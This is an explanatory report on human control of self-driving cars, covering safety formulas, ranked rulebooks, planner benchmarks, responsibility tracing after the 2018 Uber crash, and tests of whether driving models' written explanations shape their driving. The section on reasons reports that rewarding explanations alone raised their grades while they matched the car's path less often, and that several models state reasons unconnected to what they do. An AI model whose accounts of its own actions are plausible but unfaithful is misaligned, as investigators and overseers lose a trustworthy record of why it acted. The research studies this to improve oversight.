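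They arrived at 13 categories: obeying traffic law, social legitimacy (driving in a way others find fair and courteous), environmental responsibility, fairness, efficiency, acceptance by users and the public, adapting to local norms, minimising risk, managing interactions with people, comfort, continuous control of the vehicle, handing over control, and keeping the driver and system ready to act. One manoeuvre often involves several of these. A cautious merge, for instance, can reduce risk, save fuel and respect local custom.

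The experts disagreed about how strictly automated cars should follow traffic law. Four treated obedience as a moral baseline, while one would let a car depart from the speed limit if keeping pace with traffic was safer. That expert still wanted cars to follow the rules at roundabouts, even where local drivers ignore them.

The list is useful for checking what a goal function leaves out, but it gives little guidance on how to weight the categories. Five of the 13, including environmental responsibility, rest on the answers of a single expert. Some would also be hard to score. For example, one expert said that cars should not appear threatening, which cannot be determined from a distance in metres.

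### Safe distances and ranked rules

Engineers can also put explicit limits around a learned driver without scoring anyone's reasons. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), researchers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They gave up on absolute safety at the outset, because other drivers can always hit a car that is boxed in on a motorway, and avoiding every such situation would mean staying in the car park. RSS instead turns the legal duty of care into formulas, so that the car should never cause a crash. The minimum gap to the vehicle ahead is

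d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2c

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and might still accelerate at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b or harder, while the front car might brake as hard as c. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, and a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 23 metres.

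RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. When both distances are too small, the car must make a "proper response", which here means braking. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how this can work with any driving system, treated as a black box. The system drives as long as the RSS condition holds. If the condition fails, a simple controller takes over until the car is safely within the limits again. This is attractive for opaque models because the proof concerns the simple controller, so nobody has to interpret the network.

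*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof also requires other road users to keep to certain constraints. Road conditions matter too, as *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) explains. If the car in the example is on ice and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while the vehicle ahead still has grip, the gap it needs grows to about 106 metres. A car that always kept that distance would be unbearable to ride in, so it has to determine when the road is icy.

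RSS prevents collisions, but developers need something else, such as a rulebook, to settle whether a car should cross a solid line to pass a cyclist. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. The self-driving company nuTonomy used rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave, according to *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the order may have gaps, because two rules can be equally important or the rulebook can leave open how they compare. Developers then fill the gaps for a particular place. The method in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the most serious violation on each of two paths and prefers the path where that violation is of the less important rule.

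For the car behind the cyclist, the rules in order of priority might be to hit nobody, leave the cyclist room, not cross the solid line, and keep moving. Staying behind the cyclist violates only the last rule, so the car stays there. If developers rank moving above not crossing the line, the car crosses it and passes wide. It does not pass close under either order, because no amount of time saved can make up for crowding the cyclist. That is an advantage over a weighted sum, but the strict ranking also makes the rulebook rigid. Under the original order, the car would spend an hour behind the bicycle rather than put a wheel ten centimetres over the line.

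### What the rules depend on

All these methods rely on the output of learned perception. Suppose the front vehicle in the RSS example is travelling at 30 km/h, but the network estimates 50. The correct gap is about 31 metres, but the rule will allow 23. If the network misses the vehicle altogether, there is no gap to calculate. A readable rule still helps afterwards, because engineers can establish that the car applied it correctly to a wrong speed. But they may still be unable to explain the network's error, so the hybrid system confines opacity to one part of the car without removing it.

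Turning norms into numbers also loses some of their meaning. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) presents a controller with 25 ranked rules. Its rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no behaviour can violate, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses written rules to train a model. The British Highway Code gives road users who can do more harm a greater responsibility to reduce danger, but the paper's corresponding check records only whether the car yielded in selected situations. An inspector who reads only the names of such rules could easily believe that the car respects more of the law than it does.

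The right order of priority among rules can change with the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), an ambulance on duty may put progress ahead of keeping to its side of the road. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes attempts to write such exceptions in layers, so that a monitor can distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. But every exception needs its own conditions, which the car also has to detect. Even without exceptions, 25 rules form 300 pairs that could conflict.

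Gros and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written knowledge is expensive, prone to error and hard to maintain, and that logical reasoning becomes unmanageable as the number of statements grows. Their hybrid design avoids the worst of these problems by leaving image recognition to deep learning. But the design is meant to put values, exceptions and relations between objects under control, and people still have to supply these.

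Learned planners also have trouble with combinations of rules. *DriveCombo* (2026) tested end-to-end models on 15 short routes where several traffic rules apply at once. UniAD, a well-known research model, got a driving score of 27.59, compared with 45.81 on a standard benchmark. The test included no hybrid system, so it doesn't show that written rules would have worked better.

### Hybrid and learned planners compared

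*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of hand-written and learned planners. Look kept UniAD's learned perception unchanged and replaced only its planner with each of 16 hand-written textbook planners. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the 16 scored higher than the learned planner's 32.0, and the best scored 41.8. The gain was largest with stationary and oncoming cars, and there was no gain with cars that steered at the test vehicle.

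Every planner used the same perception network, so better perception cannot explain the difference. But picking the best of 16 after the test biases the comparison toward hand-written planning, and UniAD is an older research model. The result refutes the idea that explicit planning is obsolete, but it doesn't show that a hybrid would outperform the systems now on the road.

On nuPlan, a benchmark for planners, part of the lead held by rule-based and hybrid planners evidently came from simplified traffic. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that adding a rule-based part substantially raises the scores of learned planners and that hybrids lead the benchmark. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that many learned planners struggle to match PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner whose fixed design does badly in some rare situations. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the surrounding cars react more realistically, the rule-based and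 hybrid planners lost points and the learned ones gained. In Look's nuPlan tests, the planners also received correct information about their surroundings, which removes the hybrid's main weakness.

None of these tests measures control, because a planner's score doesn't show whether it follows a regulator's instructions. A better experiment would change a value and test whether the car's behaviour changes to match. Researchers could build an end-to-end model, the same model with a rule layer, and a hybrid with an explicit goal function, with the same sensors and similar driving ability. A regulator who had no part in building them would then issue a new instruction, such as to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space and wait if there is no room.

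Each team would get the same time to carry it out. Outside testers would measure how often each car obeyed in scenes that the teams had not seen, and how much its other driving changed. Inspectors would read the rules and weights beforehand and predict what the car would do, because a rule that people can read but cannot use to predict behaviour gives them little control. The testers should run the hybrid twice in every scene, once with its own perception and once with correct information about the scene. If it obeyed reliably only with the correct information, the written goal would control the planner but give people little control over the car.

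## Whether a model's decisions follow the reasons it is given

People can try to control a learned driving model through language instead of writing a goal function. Some newer driving models write a short explanation before each manoeuvre, and a language model can take a list of human reasons as part of its instructions. An inspector could then read the model's stated reason for staying behind a cyclist, and a regulator could tell it what to consider. This gives people control only if the explanations and instructions affect how the car drives.

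### How a driving model learns to give reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and produces text and a driving path. In the early version described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a language model takes the images and the car's recent motion and writes what the car should do and why, such as nudging left because a van blocks the right side of the lane. A second network, the "action expert", then produces a path for about the next six seconds.

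The model learned to write reasons from 700,000 video segments with explanations attached. To write an explanation, a labeller first watches only the two seconds before a driver acts and notes what might affect the driver's decision. This limit keeps the explanation from citing events the driver could not yet have seen. The labeller then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, picks the manoeuvre from a fixed list, and links it to its causes in a sentence or two. Models such as GPT-5 do most of the labelling, and NVIDIA wants people to verify about a tenth of it.

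Labellers don't ask drivers why they acted as they did. If a car slows down near a cyclist, the labeller will probably write that it slowed for the cyclist, even if the driver was looking for a parking space. *CARE-Drive* objects that a model like Alpamayo, trained on explanations that people wrote afterwards, may learn to produce plausible reasons without connecting them to its own decisions.

NVIDIA then applied reinforcement learning with several rewards. For one, a larger model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference. Another used rules to check whether the explanation described the same manoeuvre as the path, and another penalised unsafe paths. The table gives the results for a small version of the model.

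| Training | Explanation grade | Text–path consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With a reward for consistency as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a model only for its explanations, the explanations scored higher but matched the car's path less often. Someone who judged the model by its text alone would have seen only the improvement.

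The consistency reward repaired the mismatch, but text and path can agree without one causing the other, because both depend on the same images. The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a path by repeating the step

a ← a + δ × v(a, o, reason)

Here a is the list of planned accelerations and curvatures, o is the images and motion history, δ is a small step size and v is the learned network. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert uses the images, the motion history and the written reason together. The output of v can therefore depend on o alone and not on the reason. If the images and the car's speed are enough to predict what a human driver did, imitation alone does little to train v to use the text.

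Training on explanations improves driving. In difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1's best path had an average error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained only on paths. But the explanations may have helped the network learn what matters in a scene without guiding the car on the road. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that explanations can be coherent but have no causal link to the decision. *VLADriveBench* (2026) examines whether the written reasoning informs a model's actions or only accompanies them.

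### Changing the reason and watching the path

The direct way to find out is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They intercepted each model's explanation, edited it and let the model continue to a path. Since any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

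effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after a paraphrase

The two columns for edited text give the average of this effect in metres, and the camera column gives the average full shift. The last column counts the unedited cases in which the text described a move to the left or right and the path ended on that side.

| Model and test data | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
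|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to the meaning of the text, but rewriting its decision had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its reason moved the path only five millimetres more than a paraphrase did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

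Agreement between a model's stated decision and its path is poor evidence that the statement influenced the path. AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its text in 93% of the DriveLM cases, yet deleting the text affected the path more than changing the decision in it. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path.

The Alpamayo models' paths matched their stated direction about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. This figure probably understates how well the models follow their stated direction, because NVIDIA's list of manoeuvres includes small nudges within a lane, and Manalu and colleagues classified each path by the side on which it ended. If the road bends left, a car that nudges right around a van can still end up on the left. Measuring the path against the centre of the lane would be fairer.

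A car should ignore an inserted instruction to nudge right if there is a barrier on the right. A weak response to edited text may therefore be good for safety, but it means that an investigator cannot rely on the text to learn why the car acted as it did.

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the explanation from the camera images and ran three of the models again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre they described. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but do not say how common it was.

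Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found a more dangerous mismatch between Alpamayo-1.5's explanations and its planned driving. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. With the obstacle there, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it, although the model's text often mentioned it. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 metres ahead of the car. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres.

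The researchers then removed or replaced one input at a time in recordings of real driving. Deleting the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and swapping in a different explanation changed it least. The model was largely planning to continue at the car's current speed. This usually works in recorded traffic because human drivers have nearly always slowed down by the time they get close to a stationary obstacle.

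Cercola and colleagues tested the model alone and in simulation, whereas NVIDIA's production system also has a classical stack as a guardrail. Their results therefore do not show how often a car on the road would crash. One of the researchers works at NVIDIA, so the results are hard to dismiss as a rival's criticism.

### Giving a model thirteen human reasons

In *CARE-Drive*, published in February 2026, Suryana and colleagues at Delft supplied the reasons themselves and observed whether the model's decision changed. They used the cyclist scene with the double solid lines and tested three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025 that also accepts images.

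In each run, the model received a still image from a driving simulator and a written description of the scene. The description included the speeds, the lane width, the 10-metre gap to the cyclist and any vehicle behind. Acting as the decision-maker for an automated vehicle, the model had to choose between staying behind the cyclist and overtaking. Some prompts also contained the 13 kinds of reasons from the expert interviews, arranged as a policy. Under this policy, avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the other reasons by stated principles.

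The researchers also varied how they asked for the decision. In some prompts they asked for it directly, in some they told the model to reason step by step ("chain of thought"), and in others they told it to work through both options as separate branches ("tree of thought"). They ran each prompt 30 times because the output varies by chance. In the scene below, the opposite lane was empty and the car had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds.

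| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons and chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reasons and tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model chose to overtake when it was not given the reasons. The researchers report the same result when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, although their printed counts cover only the plain prompt. Without that control, the step-by-step instruction alone might explain the change.

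*CARE-Drive* says in its abstract that it tests whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but says in its discussion that the framework makes no causal claim. Both statements are slightly inaccurate. The researchers added a block of text and kept everything else the same, so they can conclude that the text changed the decision. But they always supplied all 13 reasons together, so they can't tell which part of the text was responsible.

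Permission to cross the line may have influenced the model more than the reasons themselves. The policy presents legality as one consideration to weigh against comfort, efficiency and fairness, which a model may treat as permission to cross regardless of the cyclist's discomfort. The researchers could have tested this with a second policy of the same length that put the law above everything except avoiding harm. If the model then stayed behind the cyclist, that would show that the policy's content matters and not just its presence.

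The perfect score also comes from repeating a single scene. A model that recommends overtaking 90% of the time would still score 30 out of 30 in about one in every 24 sets of 30 runs, and more repetitions on this road would not show what the model would recommend on another.

### What changed the decision

For the second stage, the researchers kept the largest model, the reasons and the tree-of-thought prompt. They placed an oncoming car in the scene and varied five things: the time to collision with that car, whether a vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation to a few sentences. The 120 combinations, with 30 runs each, make 3,600 decisions. They summarised these with a logistic regression, which gives the probability p of overtaking:

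ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

T is the time to collision, rescaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. F is the following time, rescaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1. B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, U is 1 if there is an urgent passenger, and L is 1 if there is a limit on the explanation. Otherwise, each is 0.

Suppose the oncoming car is 8.5 seconds away, nobody is behind, the passenger is in no hurry and the car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds. With no limit on the explanation, the right-hand side is −1.953 + 3.015 − 0.049 = 1.013, so

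p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.013)) ≈ 0.73

With a short explanation, it falls by 4.184 to −3.171, and p is about 0.04. In earlier runs of the same situation, the model overtook in 93% of cases with no limit and in none with a short explanation. The formula predicts the direction of the change correctly but fits only roughly, partly because it has no terms for how the factors combine.

The time to collision has a sensible effect. Raising it from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds increases the predicted probability of overtaking from 12% to 74%, if the other variables are all 0.

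The effect of a vehicle behind is harder to interpret. In the regression, a vehicle behind makes overtaking more likely, but in the earlier runs without oncoming traffic, it reduced overtaking from 77% to 40% with the same prompt and unlimited explanations. The regression could not show this reversal because every scene in it has an oncoming car.

Passenger urgency more than halved the odds of overtaking. None of the experts interviewed put the passenger's wishes first, so a small effect would make sense, but urgency is not a reason to stay behind. The model may treat any mention of hurry as a warning sign, but the experiment cannot establish this.

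Following time had no significant effect (p-value 0.70), although several experts favoured overtaking because a car that follows for a long time puts stress on the cyclist. But this was a weak test, because the researchers assumed that a cyclist becomes uncomfortable at 10 seconds and tried no following time shorter than 12. The model could therefore have treated the discomfort as fully present in every run. A range from 3 to 30 seconds would have been a better test.

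The limit on the explanation's length had the largest effect. Its coefficient is larger than the effect of going from the shortest time to collision to the longest, although the number of sentences the model writes has no bearing on the reasons of any cyclist, passenger or legislator. *CARE-Drive* suggests that the limit leaves the model less room to reason. This is plausible, because these models do part of their reasoning in the text they produce. But a company that shortened the output to save time could unintentionally change how the car responds to oncoming traffic.

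### Choosing the prompt by its answer

The researchers chose the prompt for the second stage because it agreed best with the experts, most of whom had favoured overtaking. This selection partly explains the prompt's agreement with the experts in the first scene, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

More seriously, they also counted overtaking as agreement when a car was coming the other way, although the experts had judged a road with an empty opposite lane. *CARE-Drive* treats the 93% as a sign that tree-of-thought prompting stays aligned with expert judgement, and the 30% for chain of thought as a collapse. The researchers point out that 8.5 seconds is a cautious gap, since drivers in a study on real roads overtook cyclists with an average of 3.3 seconds to spare. That may make overtaking defensible, but the experts were not asked about overtaking with a car approaching.

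*CARE-Drive* also describes the first step inconsistently. According to the method section, the researchers set no limit on the length of the explanation, but according to the results section, they asked for a few sentences. The results fit the second description better. When the researchers ran the same scene again, the model overtook in 29 of 30 runs with short explanations, whichever style of reasoning it used. With unlimited explanations, it overtook in only 15 runs with chain of thought and 23 with tree of thought. So the 30 out of 30 result probably came from short explanations, the setting in which the model rarely overtook beside an oncoming car.

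The models in the experiment do not drive, either. With an oncoming car, an answer with no length limit took 18 to 20 seconds, by which time the gap would have changed completely. For a demonstration in the simulator, the researchers switched to short answers and had the car match the cyclist's speed while it waited. The car overtook when the opposite lane was empty and stayed behind when it was not. This is reassuring, but it differs from the recommendations produced with the selected prompt when explanations had no length limit.

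GPT-4.1 was already out of date when *CARE-Drive* appeared. The researchers left out GPT-5.2 because of cost and access. A newer model might respond more consistently to the same reasons, and the method would work on it without changes.

### Whether following a prompt is tracking

A model that follows a written policy can arguably meet the tracking condition, which allows any mechanism that responds to the relevant reasons, since a written policy is one way to convey those reasons. If a regulator writes that harm to cyclists outweighs delay and the car's decisions change accordingly, the regulator has influenced the car through written instructions, much as with a goal function. The model's response to the time to collision is also the kind of "what if" sensitivity that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for.

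But if a model follows whatever policy it receives, its decisions depend on whoever writes the policy. A manufacturer could add a line favouring the passenger, and the model might follow that too. The experiment examines how the policy affects the decision, but not whether the policy expresses the reasons of the people affected.

In the second stage, the image also never changed, and the researchers gave the time to collision as a number in the text, so they tested whether the model responds to a written statement that a car is 1.7 seconds away. A driving model has to see the car and judge the gap itself. Alpamayo-1.5 often failed to brake even when its own text mentioned the obstacle.

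Tracking also requires that irrelevant details leave the decision alone. A simple score can combine the two demands:

S = share of decisions that change with a relevant fact − share that change with an irrelevant detail

S is 1 for a model that always responds to what matters and never to anything else. In *CARE-Drive*, varying the time to collision across its full range changes the predicted rate of overtaking by 62 percentage points, while varying the length of the explanation changed the measured rate by 93 points in the oncoming scene. S is below zero on this comparison, which is rough because the figures come from different conditions.

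The researchers also never changed the line on the road. Without the reasons, the models always stayed behind, which *CARE-Drive* interprets as strict rule compliance, but it could equally be a general reluctance to overtake. The researchers could have distinguished the two simply by replacing the solid lines with broken ones. A model that still stayed behind every time would not be responding to the legislator's reasons.

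*CARE-Drive* is therefore more useful for finding failures of tracking than for certifying that a model tracks reasons. It showed that a trivial formatting instruction can reverse a safety decision, which a test of collision rates alone might have missed.

### Reading and altering the model from inside

If a model's own explanation is unreliable, researchers can examine the numbers inside the model instead. Cercola and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish scenes with an obstacle from matching empty ones, using Alpamayo-1.5's internal representation of the images. The classifier scored 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The representation therefore contained information about whether an obstacle was present, but this alone does not show that the model used it.

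To find out whether the model was able to brake, they added a correction to each step of the path generator:

a ← a + δ × v(a, o, reason) − η × ∇E(a)

E increases as the path runs further past a safe stopping point, so its gradient ∇E points towards more dangerous paths, and subtracting it moves the plan back towards safer ones. The number η sets the strength of this correction. The researchers changed none of the model's parameters. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining collisions, the obstacle was only 8 metres ahead, which left too little room to stop.

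They also ran 24 simulations in which a vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The car hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of them without the correction, but had no collisions once the correction was applied. The uncorrected model had detected the hazard and was able to plan a stop, but detecting the hazard had too little effect on its planning.

This is further evidence that people can insert a missing priority into a trained network. But the correction still needs the obstacle's location and a signal for when to act. When Cercola and colleagues estimated these from the model's own representation, collisions in the planned paths at new simulated sites fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. The same estimator failed in a different simulator. After retraining, it could detect vehicles again but had trouble distinguishing stopped vehicles from moving ones, and a car that braked for both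 would be unusable. The correction is also an explicit goal outside the network, so the result is a hybrid system.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that people could recognise and adjust. They applied sparse autoencoders, the tool that Motzkus and Bernhard used on GTRS, to a small single-camera planner. When they edited a green traffic light to red, a few features changed sharply and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop.

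They then increased individual features by hand and checked whether the planner's braking changed as the edited images suggested it should. It changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Increasing a feature that responds to stop signs therefore does not reliably make the planner brake.

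Gagvani and colleagues also used groups of features to identify, with 98.3% accuracy, whether the planner was to turn left, turn right or go straight. This result is weaker than it sounds because the planner receives that instruction as an input. More informatively, the route instruction and the recent motion each explained more of the variation in the features than the image did on its own. They ran all these tests on recorded drives, in which the planner's choices have no effect on what happens next.

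Motional's planner acts through its named concepts, so they affect what the car does, though they can be wrong, as they were beside the traffic cone. By contrast, a sentence from Alpamayo may have no effect on the car.

### A test that would settle it

The deciding test would combine the questions from *CARE-Drive* with the matched scenes from Cercola and colleagues, using a model that actually drives. Beforehand, a regulator would list the facts that should change the car's behaviour behind the cyclist, and in which direction. These might be a broken line instead of a solid one, a nearer oncoming car, a cyclist who starts to wobble, or 30 seconds of following instead of three. The regulator would also list details that should make no difference, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket or the length of the explanation.

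The researchers would then build pairs of scenes that differ in one of these respects. The changes must appear in the camera images, because a car on the road receives no verbal description of its surroundings. The car's recent speed must be the same in both scenes of a pair. Otherwise, a model that simply continues at its recent speed could seem to respond to the cyclist. The researchers would score the path the car drives and ignore any action stated in the model's text.

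In a second round, they would keep the scene unchanged and edit the model's explanation, as Manalu and colleagues did, with a paraphrase as the control. They would use only plausible alternatives, such as waiting when both waiting and passing are safe, so that good driving would never require the car to ignore the text. The two rounds together have four possible results.

| Path follows the relevant facts | Path follows the written reason | What it would mean |
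|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The car tracks the listed reasons, and its explanations are some evidence of why it acts |
| Yes | No | The car tracks the reasons, but investigators should not rely on its explanations |
| No | Yes | Whoever or whatever produces the text steers the car, even when the text is wrong |
| No | No | The car does not track the reasons, however good its explanations sound |

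The second result would satisfy the tracking condition but leave people after a crash without an account they could trust.

The researchers would need many different scenes instead of many repetitions of one. If a car responded correctly in all 300 of 300 randomly chosen pairs, they could say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such pairs. Someone other than the manufacturer should choose the pairs, and the model should run with the same settings as in the car, including any limit on its text. Outsiders could already run this test on Alpamayo because NVIDIA has released the model, but they could test Tesla's, Wayve's or Waymo's models only with the company's cooperation.

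## How to test whether a person's control is genuine

*CARE-Drive* and the matched scenes test how a driving model responds to human reasons. A car could pass every such test without anyone being in control of it, because the tracing condition depends on what people know and can do. Testing the human side is hard because the signs that are easy to check, such as a brake pedal within reach, a signed declaration or a driver who says she feels in control, can all be present when control is only nominal.

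### Four properties of a system under control

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that designers can look for. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions and sorted the ideas into themes. Their list is a proposal based on reasoning rather than experiment. As an example, they imagine a car that can complete a whole trip by itself in normal conditions. The driver must stay alert but need not hold the wheel, and the car does not monitor her attention.

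The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". An operational design domain covers where a car can drive, and the moral version adds where it ought to drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can injure someone but is meant for nails. This test might catch a robotaxi that drives past schools at pick-up time because its software can handle the street, even though the school district has asked the company to keep it away. The boundary will often be blurred, since people disagree about morals and many moral considerations are hard to quantify. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not software, to decide when a car may cross it.

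People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. The driver of the imagined car would be in danger if she thought it was still steering after it had returned control to her. Calvert and colleagues describe a real case from aviation. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, did not know that a new automatic control system was on board, so they had controls but did not understand what they were working against.

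The third property concerns ability and authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Flemisch and others, which amounts to

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should not be held responsible for more than they have the authority to decide, or given authority over more than they can handle. The driver of the imagined car may brake at any time and is responsible for the whole trip, but she becomes less able to control the car as she loses track of the traffic. Checking only legal authority would miss this problem, and would also miss a manager who has the final say over hiring but simply approves a program's recommendations.

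Finally, explicit links should connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Someone who decides how cars should treat solid lines must realise at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator must later be able to trace the car's behaviour back to that decision. A company would fail this test if hundreds of people contributed to a behaviour and nobody could find out who chose it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

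They regard all four properties as necessary but not jointly sufficient. An inspector can therefore conclude that a system is not under meaningful human control if it completely lacks one of them, but having all four does not establish that it is. Each property comes in degrees, and they leave the question of how much is enough to a detailed analysis of each case.

### Tracing a crash back to people

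Calvert and others at Delft developed a way to score tracing, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues call an "evaluation cascade". Calvert summarises the approach, which works roughly as follows:

1. Identify the components of the system, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, group the core components under vehicle and driver.
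2. Identify everyone who could influence how these components behave, including people far from the road.
3. Assess how far each of them can exert meaningful control.
4. Express the result as a score, and look for the places where tracing is weak.

For the third step, a related Delft taxonomy supplies three things to assess: a person's knowledge of the system, their capability to act and their awareness of being morally responsible. The definition of tracing suggests how to combine them. Because a single person must meet the whole condition, each person should count only as much as their weakest point, and the system as much as its strongest person:

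tracing = highest value, over all people, of min(knowledge, capability, awareness)

Suppose an engineer scores 5 out of 5 for knowledge and capability but 1 for awareness, while the driver scores 5 for awareness and capability but 1 for knowledge. The formula gives 1, which exposes a responsibility gap that their average scores of 3.7 would hide.

The March 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what the method can reveal. A test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to rely on the safety operator for emergency braking, but the operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before impact. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its cars and rarely used its recordings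 to check whether operators were paying attention.

| People | Knowledge of the system | Capability to prevent the crash | Awareness of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator | Partial: knew she had to supervise, but not necessarily how the software would fail | Probably, if she had been watching | Supervising was her job |
| Engineers | Good on the braking limits, poor on how the software would treat this pedestrian | Yes, before the trip | Unclear |
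| Managers | Weak: the NTSB found the company's risk assessment inadequate | Yes, by restoring the second operator or checking the recordings | Unclear |

Another assessor could judge some of these entries differently, but the table still explains more than the operator's phone use alone. Everyone had some power to prevent the crash, but it isn't clear that anyone also understood the car well and knew they were responsible. The table also helps identify improvements. A second operator would have made supervision more dependable, and a better risk assessment would have improved the managers' knowledge.

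An assessor who assigns a score after a crash may be biased by knowing what went wrong. Before the crash, an assessor might have given the same managers good marks for having a trained operator in every car. Regulators would need to know whether independent assessors give similar scores without knowing the outcome.

### Attention and intention

The Uber operator's case also shows that a person can have the power to act without being in a state to use it. Sterz and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that oversight is effective only if the person has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

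Power and access to the facts largely overlap with the Delft properties, but checking self-control and intentions would catch other failures. A tired driver may know what to watch for but be unable to keep watching. A remote assistant may be alert and well informed but mainly want to clear the queue, particularly if the company rewards fast answers. Sterz and colleagues also consider how system design and the working environment affect oversight, so a test should examine shift lengths and performance targets as well as the individual.

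### What Tesla drivers said

It is hard to test in a laboratory whether people keep watching over months of ordinary driving. Nordhoff and others interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta by video, for an average of 78 minutes each. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses 99 of these interviews, leaving out four conducted in German. The participants came from online Tesla groups and were mostly in North America. Tesla had selected the Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they may have been more careful than ordinary owners. The interviews also predate version 12 of the software, which uses a single network.

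To test tracing, the researchers used Tesla's instructions as the standard. Drivers had to know that they should stay alert with their hands on the wheel, be ready to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. Each count below is the number of drivers who mentioned that theme, and one driver could mention several.

| Requirement | What drivers said |
|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands: 39. One hand: 13. Depends on which system is on: 16 |
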